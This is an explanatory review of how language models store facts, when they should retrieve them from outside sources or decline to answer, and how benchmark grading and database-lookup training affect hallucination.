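# Language models that look facts up or say they do not know: designs, training and evidence

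## What it means for a model to defer or to decline

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one short piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. People use these programs to get facts such as dates, drug doses and the names of ministers. A model produces wrong facts as fluently as right ones, and researchers call the wrong ones hallucinations. Engineers have two main remedies. They can connect the model to an outside source, such as a database or a web search, and have it take the fact from there, or they can have the system hold back answers that are likely to be wrong. The second remedy can appear to work simply because a system that answers fewer questions makes fewer mistakes. It is harder to establish whether a method makes a model better at separating the questions it can answer from the ones it cannot.

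A user might ask a system how many people lived in Boston, the town in Lincolnshire, England, at the 2001 census. The answer is 35,124, according to a document in a test case from *MemDuet* (2026), a paper on how models reason over long texts. The system can answer from memory, without a source, or look the number up while answering. It can also give a number with doubt attached ("about 35,000, but I am not sure") or decline, saying that it does not know. Looking the number up can still lead to a wrong answer, because the same document also gives 66,900, the population of the wider borough in 2015, and a system could easily return that figure. The best response depends on how likely the remembered number is to be right and on the drawbacks of a wrong answer, a search and a non-answer.

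### Facts held in the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. When a sentence about Boston's population appears in the training text, the weights shift slightly to make that wording more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the figure. Facts stored in the weights this way make up the model's parametric memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews research that traced this memory to the feed-forward layers, blocks of the network in which a pattern in the input brings up an associated output. Researchers have located individual facts in these layers and edited them.

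A model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it retained. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, holds about 675 megabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data.

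Rare facts fare worst. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and some had fewer than fifty. An automated system then checked whether the references existed. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the quality of recall followed a curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

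P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic occurs in training data. The function σ is S-shaped and keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. On this account, repetition strengthens the trace of a fact, extra parameters reduce the interference, and recall succeeds when the trace is strong relative to the interference. The curve is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

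Researchers used to attribute such failures to limited storage capacity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) found that on their 4,000 most obscure questions, a 20-billion-parameter model got 16% right and GPT-3 only 19%. Newer models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions (where a band played its first show, and which band played its first show there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly.

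Obscurity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Models built for intermediate reasoning, when they used it before answering, recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall. The test may overstate storage, since a hundred words of context can help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, the result complicates the idea of a knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a model can answer reliably from parametric memory and those it cannot. Where that line falls depends on the direction of the question and on how much the model computes before answering.

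Models fail on recent facts because their training data end at a cutoff date and their weights hold nothing later. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events, told them to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating, and looked for the date at which scores dropped. On questions about events after that date, xAI's Grok-4 declined to answer 77%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, even though its average score had fallen from 0.72 to 0.19 out of 2.

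Facts that have changed are riskier for a model than new facts, because the old value is still in its weights. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers, it cited older, looser American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. A right answer also does not prove that the model had the fact. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a model without search correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed after its training data ended, so it must have inferred or guessed those answers.

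### Retrieval and tool calls

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model relevant text before it answers. The original design, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), retrieves text from Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the question. The system scores each passage by multiplying its list by the question's, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then joins the highest-scoring passages to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text.

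RAG of this kind searches on every question. With a tool call, the model triggers the search by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software (the harness) runs the request and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that tools solve a storage problem but create a control problem. The model no longer needs to hold every fact, but something has to decide when its memory is good enough and what to do when a search result contradicts that memory.

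A model defers when it takes a fact from an outside source instead of from its weights, and it can search without deferring. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so the weights must have supplied at least part of those answers. Poor passages can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a retrieved passage, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. Where the answer became wrong, only 14% of the passages contained the correct answer.

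### History

Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020 and showed that replacing its collection of passages with a newer one updates the system's knowledge. In 2023 Schick and colleagues' *Toolformer* described a model that taught itself to insert calls to tools, including search, into the text it was writing. The same year Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject of a question is obscure. They measured obscurity by Wikipedia page views and set a separate threshold for each type of question. With GPT-3 their best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. Their rule depends on the subject's popularity and ignores the model's confidence in the particular answer. Yona and colleagues now propose using that confidence to decide when to search.

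### Declining for lack of knowledge, and other refusals

A model abstains when it says it does not know or declines to answer for lack of knowledge. It may do so after a failed search or a failed attempt at recall. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention with questions about the video game Minecraft. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The right answer is 4, but the game's wiki did not document the item until July 2025, and the searchable copy of the wiki stopped at the end of March. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text it had did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without search, made up the answer 8. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points.

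Thakur and colleagues call that last reply a premise denial and do not count it as abstention. A premise denial is an unsupported claim that the thing asked about does not exist. An old copy of a wiki cannot show that an item is missing from today's game, so the denial is a guess even if it happens to be right. It also sounds more authoritative than an admission of ignorance, which makes it easy for a user or another program to accept.

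Refusing because a policy forbids the answer is different from declining for lack of knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote pairs of near-identical requests, such as how to find the phone number of a fictional person and of a real one. The fictional person has no number to find, while a privacy rule may forbid giving out the real person's number even if the model could supply it. The replies can look much the same, but the two kinds of refusal only partly overlapped inside the models.

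Much of the literature uses one word, "abstention", for different kinds of refusal. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines it as any refusal to answer, whether because the question is unanswerable, the model lacks the knowledge or the request conflicts with human values. The survey also counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention. Under this definition, training a model only to refuse dangerous requests increases its abstention without making it better at recognizing what it knows.

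### Coverage, risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, which equals coverage × (1 − risk). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use two imaginary models to show how these numbers mislead. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while model B answers 80% and gets 90% right. Put 10,000 questions to each:

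| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 500 | 8,000 |
| Right | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong | 5 | 800 |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

B is more accurate and A gives fewer wrong answers, but we cannot tell from the table which model abstains better. Suppose B kept only the 500 answers it was most confident in. If all 800 of its errors are among its less confident answers, those 500 contain no errors and B does better than A. But if B was highly confident in many of its errors, it does worse than A.

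The problem is even clearer if B withholds answers at random, keeping only one in sixteen. It then gives 500 answers, about 50 of them wrong, and its wrong answers fall from 8% of all questions to 0.5%. Its risk is still 10%, because it is no better at choosing which questions to answer. A fair test compares the two models' risk at the same coverage, as Zhang and colleagues do in their training experiments.

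Tests with deliberately unanswerable questions need a similar safeguard. The correct abstention rate in *DeclineCraft* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model responds that it lacks the answer. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. Thakur and colleagues therefore also report how often a model attempts the answerable questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for the same problem with an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model declines.

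To abstain well, a model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 60% of the answers to which it assigns 60% confidence are right. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out its errors.

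Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was well calibrated but only weakly able to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. A quarter of its answers were wrong, and a randomly drawn right answer had a 71% chance of carrying more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, which is within the range they found in published studies. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 right answers in every 1,000.

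They would rather keep those answers and word each one to show doubt according to how consistently the model repeats it when asked again. They acknowledge that hedging every answer equally would give readers no way to judge which are more reliable. But hedges that track the model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the confidence itself does. The user receives more right answers than under abstention, but also more errors, and has to tell them apart where the hedges do not.

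## The best rule for answering, looking up or declining, in theory

Take a system that has no search tool and can only answer or decline. Score a correct answer as 1 point and an abstention as 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If p is the chance that the system's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

points. Declining earns nothing, so the system should answer only when this average is above zero, which happens when

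p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, L is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the good, as it might be with a drug dose, the system should answer only when p is above 0.9.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Chow's machine could reject a character instead of guessing, which engineers call a reject option. It should reject when the chance of an error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. In the scoring above, declining loses 1 point compared with a right answer and an error loses 1 + L, so the system should decline when 1 − p exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is the same threshold. Chow also showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection.

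So the best policy is to rank questions by p and answer those with the highest p first, and L only determines where to stop. Raising L makes a system answer less often. The system needs better estimates of p to make fewer errors at the same coverage.

Many tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Some exams for people discourage guessing. *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the American SAT, which until 2016 deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. That sets the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess among five options gains nothing on average, but ruling out one option makes guessing worthwhile.

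Developers can also use such scores as training rewards. A common ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive that this reward favours answering only when the probability of being correct, p, is above 0.5. They object that it treats all questions as equally difficult, and they derive an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, which is larger on harder questions. But answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so their reward strengthens the incentives on each side of the threshold while leaving the threshold at 0.5.

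### Adding a lookup

Now give the system a search tool. A lookup costs c points in time and money and leads to a right answer with probability q. If the system passes on whatever it finds, a lookup is worth

q − (1 − q)L − c

With L = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a lookup is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Answering from memory is worth 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.7 only when p is above 0.85. Without the tool, the system should answer from memory whenever p is above 0.5. With the tool, it should never decline, because a lookup is always worth more than the zero it would get for declining. In general, the system should answer from memory when p exceeds q − c/(1 + L).

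Some failed lookups are easy to spot, such as when the search returns nothing relevant. If the system can always tell that a lookup failed and then declines, it loses only c on a failure. The lookup is then worth q − c = 0.8, and the threshold for answering from memory without searching rises to 0.9. The system could do better still by answering from memory after a failed search whenever p is above 0.5. The threshold for skipping the search would then be about 0.94, provided that a failed search is no evidence against the remembered answer.

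If the source is poor, with q at 0.5, and the system can't tell when a lookup has failed, a lookup is worth 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1. That is worse than declining, so the system should go back to the rule for memory alone. If it can detect failures, a lookup is worth 0.4, and searching is better than answering from memory as long as p is below 0.7.

The penalty matters too. Here are the results for c = 0.1 and q = 0.9:

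| Penalty L | No lookup: answer if p exceeds | Value of a lookup, failures unnoticed | Use memory if p exceeds | Value of a lookup, declining after a failure | Use memory if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, a source that is wrong one time in ten is not reliable enough to use without checking, and the system should decline unless its memory is more reliable than that. If the system can detect the source's failures, the source is worth using again. Detecting them doesn't improve the score in the top row, because right-or-wrong grading penalizes a wrong answer no more than a refusal.

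Mallen and colleagues' popularity threshold is a rough version of this rule, with page views standing in for p.

### Why training produces wrong guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation of why models so often guess when this rule would have them decline. The first part shows that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. The second part concerns the later stages, known as post-training, and attributes the guessing to how developers grade their models.

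The first part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

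error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in generation. If it accepts a false statement, the model must generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. The missing probability goes to other statements, and most of it goes to errors when errors far outnumber truths.

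The last two terms are corrections and are usually small. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

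A model can do badly on the test because it is too simple to capture the pattern. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. A model can also do badly because there is no pattern to find. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their date of birth, so a model that never saw the date can only guess.

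Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such guesses are from the facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the share of single occurrences estimates the chance that the next item will be new. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for people it has never read about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

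Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include questions or "I don't know" responses, as the newer theorem does. With N training examples, the newer theorem's bound holds with 99% probability after subtracting a few corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. This correction is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

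A finished system can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. By their inequality, such a program must have a large δ, since it no longer imitates the training text. A large δ does not imply that the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, because a model can decline often and still be well calibrated on the answers it gives.

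### How benchmarks reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model's best guess scores at least as well as an abstention, however uncertain the model is. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure.

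*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

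Kalai and colleagues do not think that more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They would change the main benchmarks by adding a confidence target to each question. The question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and state the penalty for a mistake. For a target t the penalty is t/(1 − t), the threshold rule solved for L. That gives 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 version gives 2 for the 75% target, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

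Benchmarks should state the penalty for errors because people disagree about how bad errors are. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often declines and one that rarely does will each do well under some penalties and badly under others. A model given the penalty can adjust, so one model can be the best under all of them. Evaluators can also check whether the model declines at the right point as the confidence target rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. They do this by comparing the model's accuracy and errors at each target, so the model does not have to state probabilities.

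In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues test the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a method for reducing hallucinations in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated penalties of 1, 3 or 9, the method raised every model's score. It also raised every score when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

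All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, without the consistency check, each scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A model with a negative score gets closer to zero even if it withholds answers at random, so the higher scores with the check at those penalties don't necessarily show that it picked out incorrect answers. Comparing scores at the same coverage would show whether it did.

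### Objections and replies

Some theorists maintain that hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove it with a diagonal argument. They number all possible models and all possible questions, and define the right answer to each question as something the model with the same number does not output. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. They give another proof based on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop running.

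These proofs count any output except the right one as a hallucination. In the first, "I don't know" would be a wrong answer, and in the second, the model may only output yes or no. They establish that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. The disagreement is over whether a model must make something up when it cannot answer, and the program with the list and the calculator shows that it need not. However, that program achieves its reliability by answering very few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which models that generalise beyond their training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones.

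The LessWrong post objects to the second part of the argument. It suggests that graders, whether people or other models, can mistake a plausible falsehood for the truth. Training would then reward the falsehood even if the model could have given the right answer, and a confidence target would not fix that. Kalai and colleagues mention the problem only briefly, in a note that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

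Another question in the post is why leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5. If developers cared only about benchmark scores, this should not have happened. They evidently care about other things too, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. The 2026 version makes the more moderate claim that accuracy scores slow the adoption of methods that reduce hallucination. This claim is easier to defend, but the theorem about guessing does not prove it, because the claim depends on how companies choose which models to release.

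The post's author also repeated a test from the 2025 paper, asking models for Kalai's birthday and telling them to reply only if they knew. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they did not know. DeepSeek's default model gave a made-up date three times in a row, but answered "I don't know" once the prompt offered that as an option. The post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, and its author acknowledges that the rest of the paper may answer the objections.

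Kalai and colleagues argue that a search tool does not settle the dispute, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer. The lookup rule leads to the same conclusion, since with L = 0 a system that has found nothing should give its best guess, however poor.

### Why lookup needs fewer parameters

So far the argument has taken p and q as given. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) examine what it takes to make either one high. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany", and assume that the values follow no pattern. They then compare models that memorise such facts with models that learn to request them from a database.

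The limit on memorising comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. Each possible collection of facts needs a state of its own, since a model in one state gives only one set of answers. If there are n people, and attribute a can take V_a values, it follows that

P ≥ (n/b) × (sum over attributes of log₂ V_a)

The number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts it stores. Houliston and colleagues use four attributes per person in their experiments: birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). That comes to about 31 bits per person, or an average of 7.8 per fact. They cite an estimate that language models store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing these facts for a million people would take at least 15.6 million parameters.

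For lookup, they show that a network of at most eight layers can retrieve facts about any number of people. It identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the start of a database query, copies the name from the question, and then copies the returned value into its answer. The weights store the procedure and the list of attributes, while the database stores the facts. The network's size therefore grows with the square of the number of attributes, but not with the number of people or values. *T1* (2025) has a similar result for arithmetic, where a model that can call a tool to check sums need not memorise a table of them.

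The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Models that memorised needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, storing roughly one bit per parameter. They needed fewer when the facts were related, such as when people with the same surname shared a birthplace and an address. Models with a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts.

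More surprisingly, models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts memorised them, even though they had a database and saw examples of its use. Given a new database, they did worse than a program that gave the same answer to every question. Access to a tool does not by itself teach a model to rely on it. In this setting, the models learned a way of querying that worked on databases they had never seen only when they were trained on more facts, too many to memorise easily.

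Houliston and colleagues also taught new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage. Scores fell most for the smaller models, but those of the larger ones also fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query the database left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps. But answers took longer with lookup, and training was sometimes unstable, so the team had to stop it early to avoid damaging other abilities.

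This is a strong argument for storing facts outside the model, but it does not help a system decide when to search. The database in the theorem always has the fact and always returns it when the query is correct, so q is 1. With q = 1, L = 1 and c = 0.1, the system should search under the lookup rule unless p is above 0.95. Real sources lack some facts, and a system that uses them needs some idea of which ones are missing.

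### What the theory assumes

The rules above use the same penalty, L, for every error, although some errors are more serious than others. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A developer can set a different L for each kind of question, or state it in the prompt. The rules also assume that the system can estimate p and q, which are much harder to supply.

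Suppose a model estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. With L = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, it answers from memory and earns 0.2 points on average, when a lookup would have earned 0.7. A model also loses points if its estimate of p is right only on average. Yona and colleagues' model, with the same 60% confidence in every answer, should look everything up, which earns 0.7 points a question. If its confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it could give the right ones from memory and look up the rest, earning 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Without a search tool the difference is larger, because answering everything earns 0.2 points a question, while giving only the right answers and declining the rest earns 0.6. A confidence target in the question cannot remove this difference, because the model has to compare the target with its own estimate of p.

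During training, developers can estimate p by having a model answer the same question several times and measuring the share of answers that are right, as Pan and colleagues do. This requires knowing the correct answer, so in use the model has to rely on some internal sign of confidence instead. Whether models have a good one is an empirical question.

The system also has to estimate q before it searches, by judging whether the source contains the fact, whether the search will find it and whether the model will read it correctly. A failed lookup is no easier to spot afterwards if the result looks plausible, as the figure for Boston's wider borough would. p and q may well be low on the same questions, since a fact that few people have written about is likely to be missing from both the source and the model's memory. With L = 1, c = 0.1 and no sign of failure, the system should decline whenever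 p is below 0.5 and q is below 0.55.

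## Experiments with models trained to query a database as they write

Houliston and colleagues tested lookup on invented people with four attributes each. But ordinary writing, such as a biography, mixes facts that a database could hold with wording that no database supplies, and nothing in the text marks which is which. Researchers have since trained models to make lookups in the middle of a sentence. They insert lookups into the training text, and the model learns to write them the same way it learns to write words.

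### Leaving facts out of pretraining

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models from scratch to query a database as they write. They call them large memory language models, or LMLMs, though the same group uses "limited memory" in later work.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words but can also be special markers that the reader never sees. In an LMLM's training text, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" has a lookup just before the date. The lookup consists of an opening marker, the name "Napoleon", a separator, the relation "Birth Date", a marker that calls for the answer, the answer itself and a closing marker. The date then appears again as ordinary prose. In use, the model writes everything up to the call for the answer, software fetches the date from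 the database and inserts it, and the model continues.

Training normally penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the whole text. Zhao and colleagues leave the returned answers out of this sum:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned answer and for the closing marker, and 1 everywhere else. Training therefore does not penalise the model for failing to predict Napoleon's birthday before the lookup, but it does penalise a badly written query or a wrong date in the prose that follows. When writing that prose, the model can copy the date from the lookup, so training does little to make it memorise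 the date.

The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert lookups into a small sample of Wikipedia text, then trained a cheaper model to annotate the rest of the roughly 3 billion tokens. Because GPT-4o had access to each full passage, some of its queries depended on later text that would not be available to a model writing from left to right. The team briefly trained another model on the sample and discarded the lookups whose wording that model predicted worst. The finished annotations also became the database, which contained 54.6 million triples, each with an entity, a relation and a value.

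GPT-4o was instructed to mark every simple fact about a named entity, whether or not a model was likely to know it. An LMLM therefore learns to look up facts by type, such as birthdays, even when it could have recalled them. This policy is sensible when the source is reliable and lookups take little compute, and the model never has to estimate its own chance of being right. But it also isn't trained to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

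Zhao and colleagues compared their largest LMLM, which had 382 million parameters, with a standard model of the same size that they trained on the same text without lookups. Their main test was FActScore, in which a model writes biographies and a second language model splits each one into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The standard model scored 14.0 and the LMLM 31.9, close to the 34.0 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both small models made about the same number of claims per biography (32 and 34), so the LMLM did not improve its score by writing less. About two thirds of its claims were still unsupported.

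The gain was smaller on T-REx, a test of completing statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ...". The LMLM had the right word among its first five in 58.1% of cases, and the standard model in 52.0%. Their scores were almost the same when only the first token counted, at 34.6% and 34.5%.

These scores do not measure how reliably the model starts a lookup on its own. In the biography test, the team raised the odds of the marker that opens a lookup about 150-fold relative to other tokens. In the T-REx test, they forced a lookup at the blank.

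Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with RAG, using models of 355 million parameters. The RAG system put four Wikipedia passages before each prompt. It scored 20.1 on biographies, against 23.9 for the LMLM, but got 75.8% on T-REx, against 58.7%. The team suggests that whole passages cover more facts than triples, and that many T-REx answers appear word for word in Wikipedia. The comparison is also uneven because the RAG system used OpenAI's original GPT-2, while the LMLM had trained on Wikipedia, the source that both tests draw on. Without retrieval, GPT-2 got 28.4% on T-REx and the team's own standard model got 44.9%.

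Facts that exist only in a database are easy to delete. Zhao and colleagues tried this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They trained an existing model to use lookups, then removed 5% of the facts from its database. On the deleted facts, the model was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never trained on them, and its other abilities did not suffer. Methods that try to remove facts by further training tended to damage related knowledge as well.

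### Searching with a hidden state

An LMLM must put its query into words, and those words must resemble an entity and relation in the database. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Its model writes a single marker where a fact should go. The software then takes the network's hidden state at that point, a long list of numbers normally used to predict the next token, and uses it as the query. It compares this list with those stored in the database, one for each fact, and inserts the text attached to the closest match. For example, after "The author of Smoke is", it inserted "Lisa Unger", and the model then repeated the name in its own prose.

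Ordinary training does not make hidden states good search queries, so Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a question that it answers. The model reads the question too and produces a second list of numbers. Let fᵢ be the list for fact i in the document and qᵢ the list for its question. Training adds the penalty

−log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch of training examples. The product fᵢ·qₖ is larger the more closely two lists agree, and the constant τ, set at 0.07, magnifies the differences. The penalty is small only if the fact's list is closer to its own question than to the other questions, which is why researchers call it a contrastive loss. Feldman and colleagues add the same penalty with facts and questions exchanged, average the two, and give the result a quarter of the weight of the masked loss.

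The model uses the questions only during training. After training, it reads the corpus again to build the database, and the software stores the model's hidden state at each marked fact along with the fact's text. Any short stretch of text can be an entry, whether or not it fits the pattern of entity, relation and value. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for an LMLM database that the team rebuilt from the same corpus.

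Small models again wrote the annotations, after training on 60,000 documents annotated by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the small models' annotations of 25 Wikipedia articles, and inspected several of the articles themselves. The small models had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but about a quarter of their annotations contained an error. Some marked text that was not a fact, and some included questions that revealed information from later in the document, which could cause the language model trained on them to store facts in its weights again.

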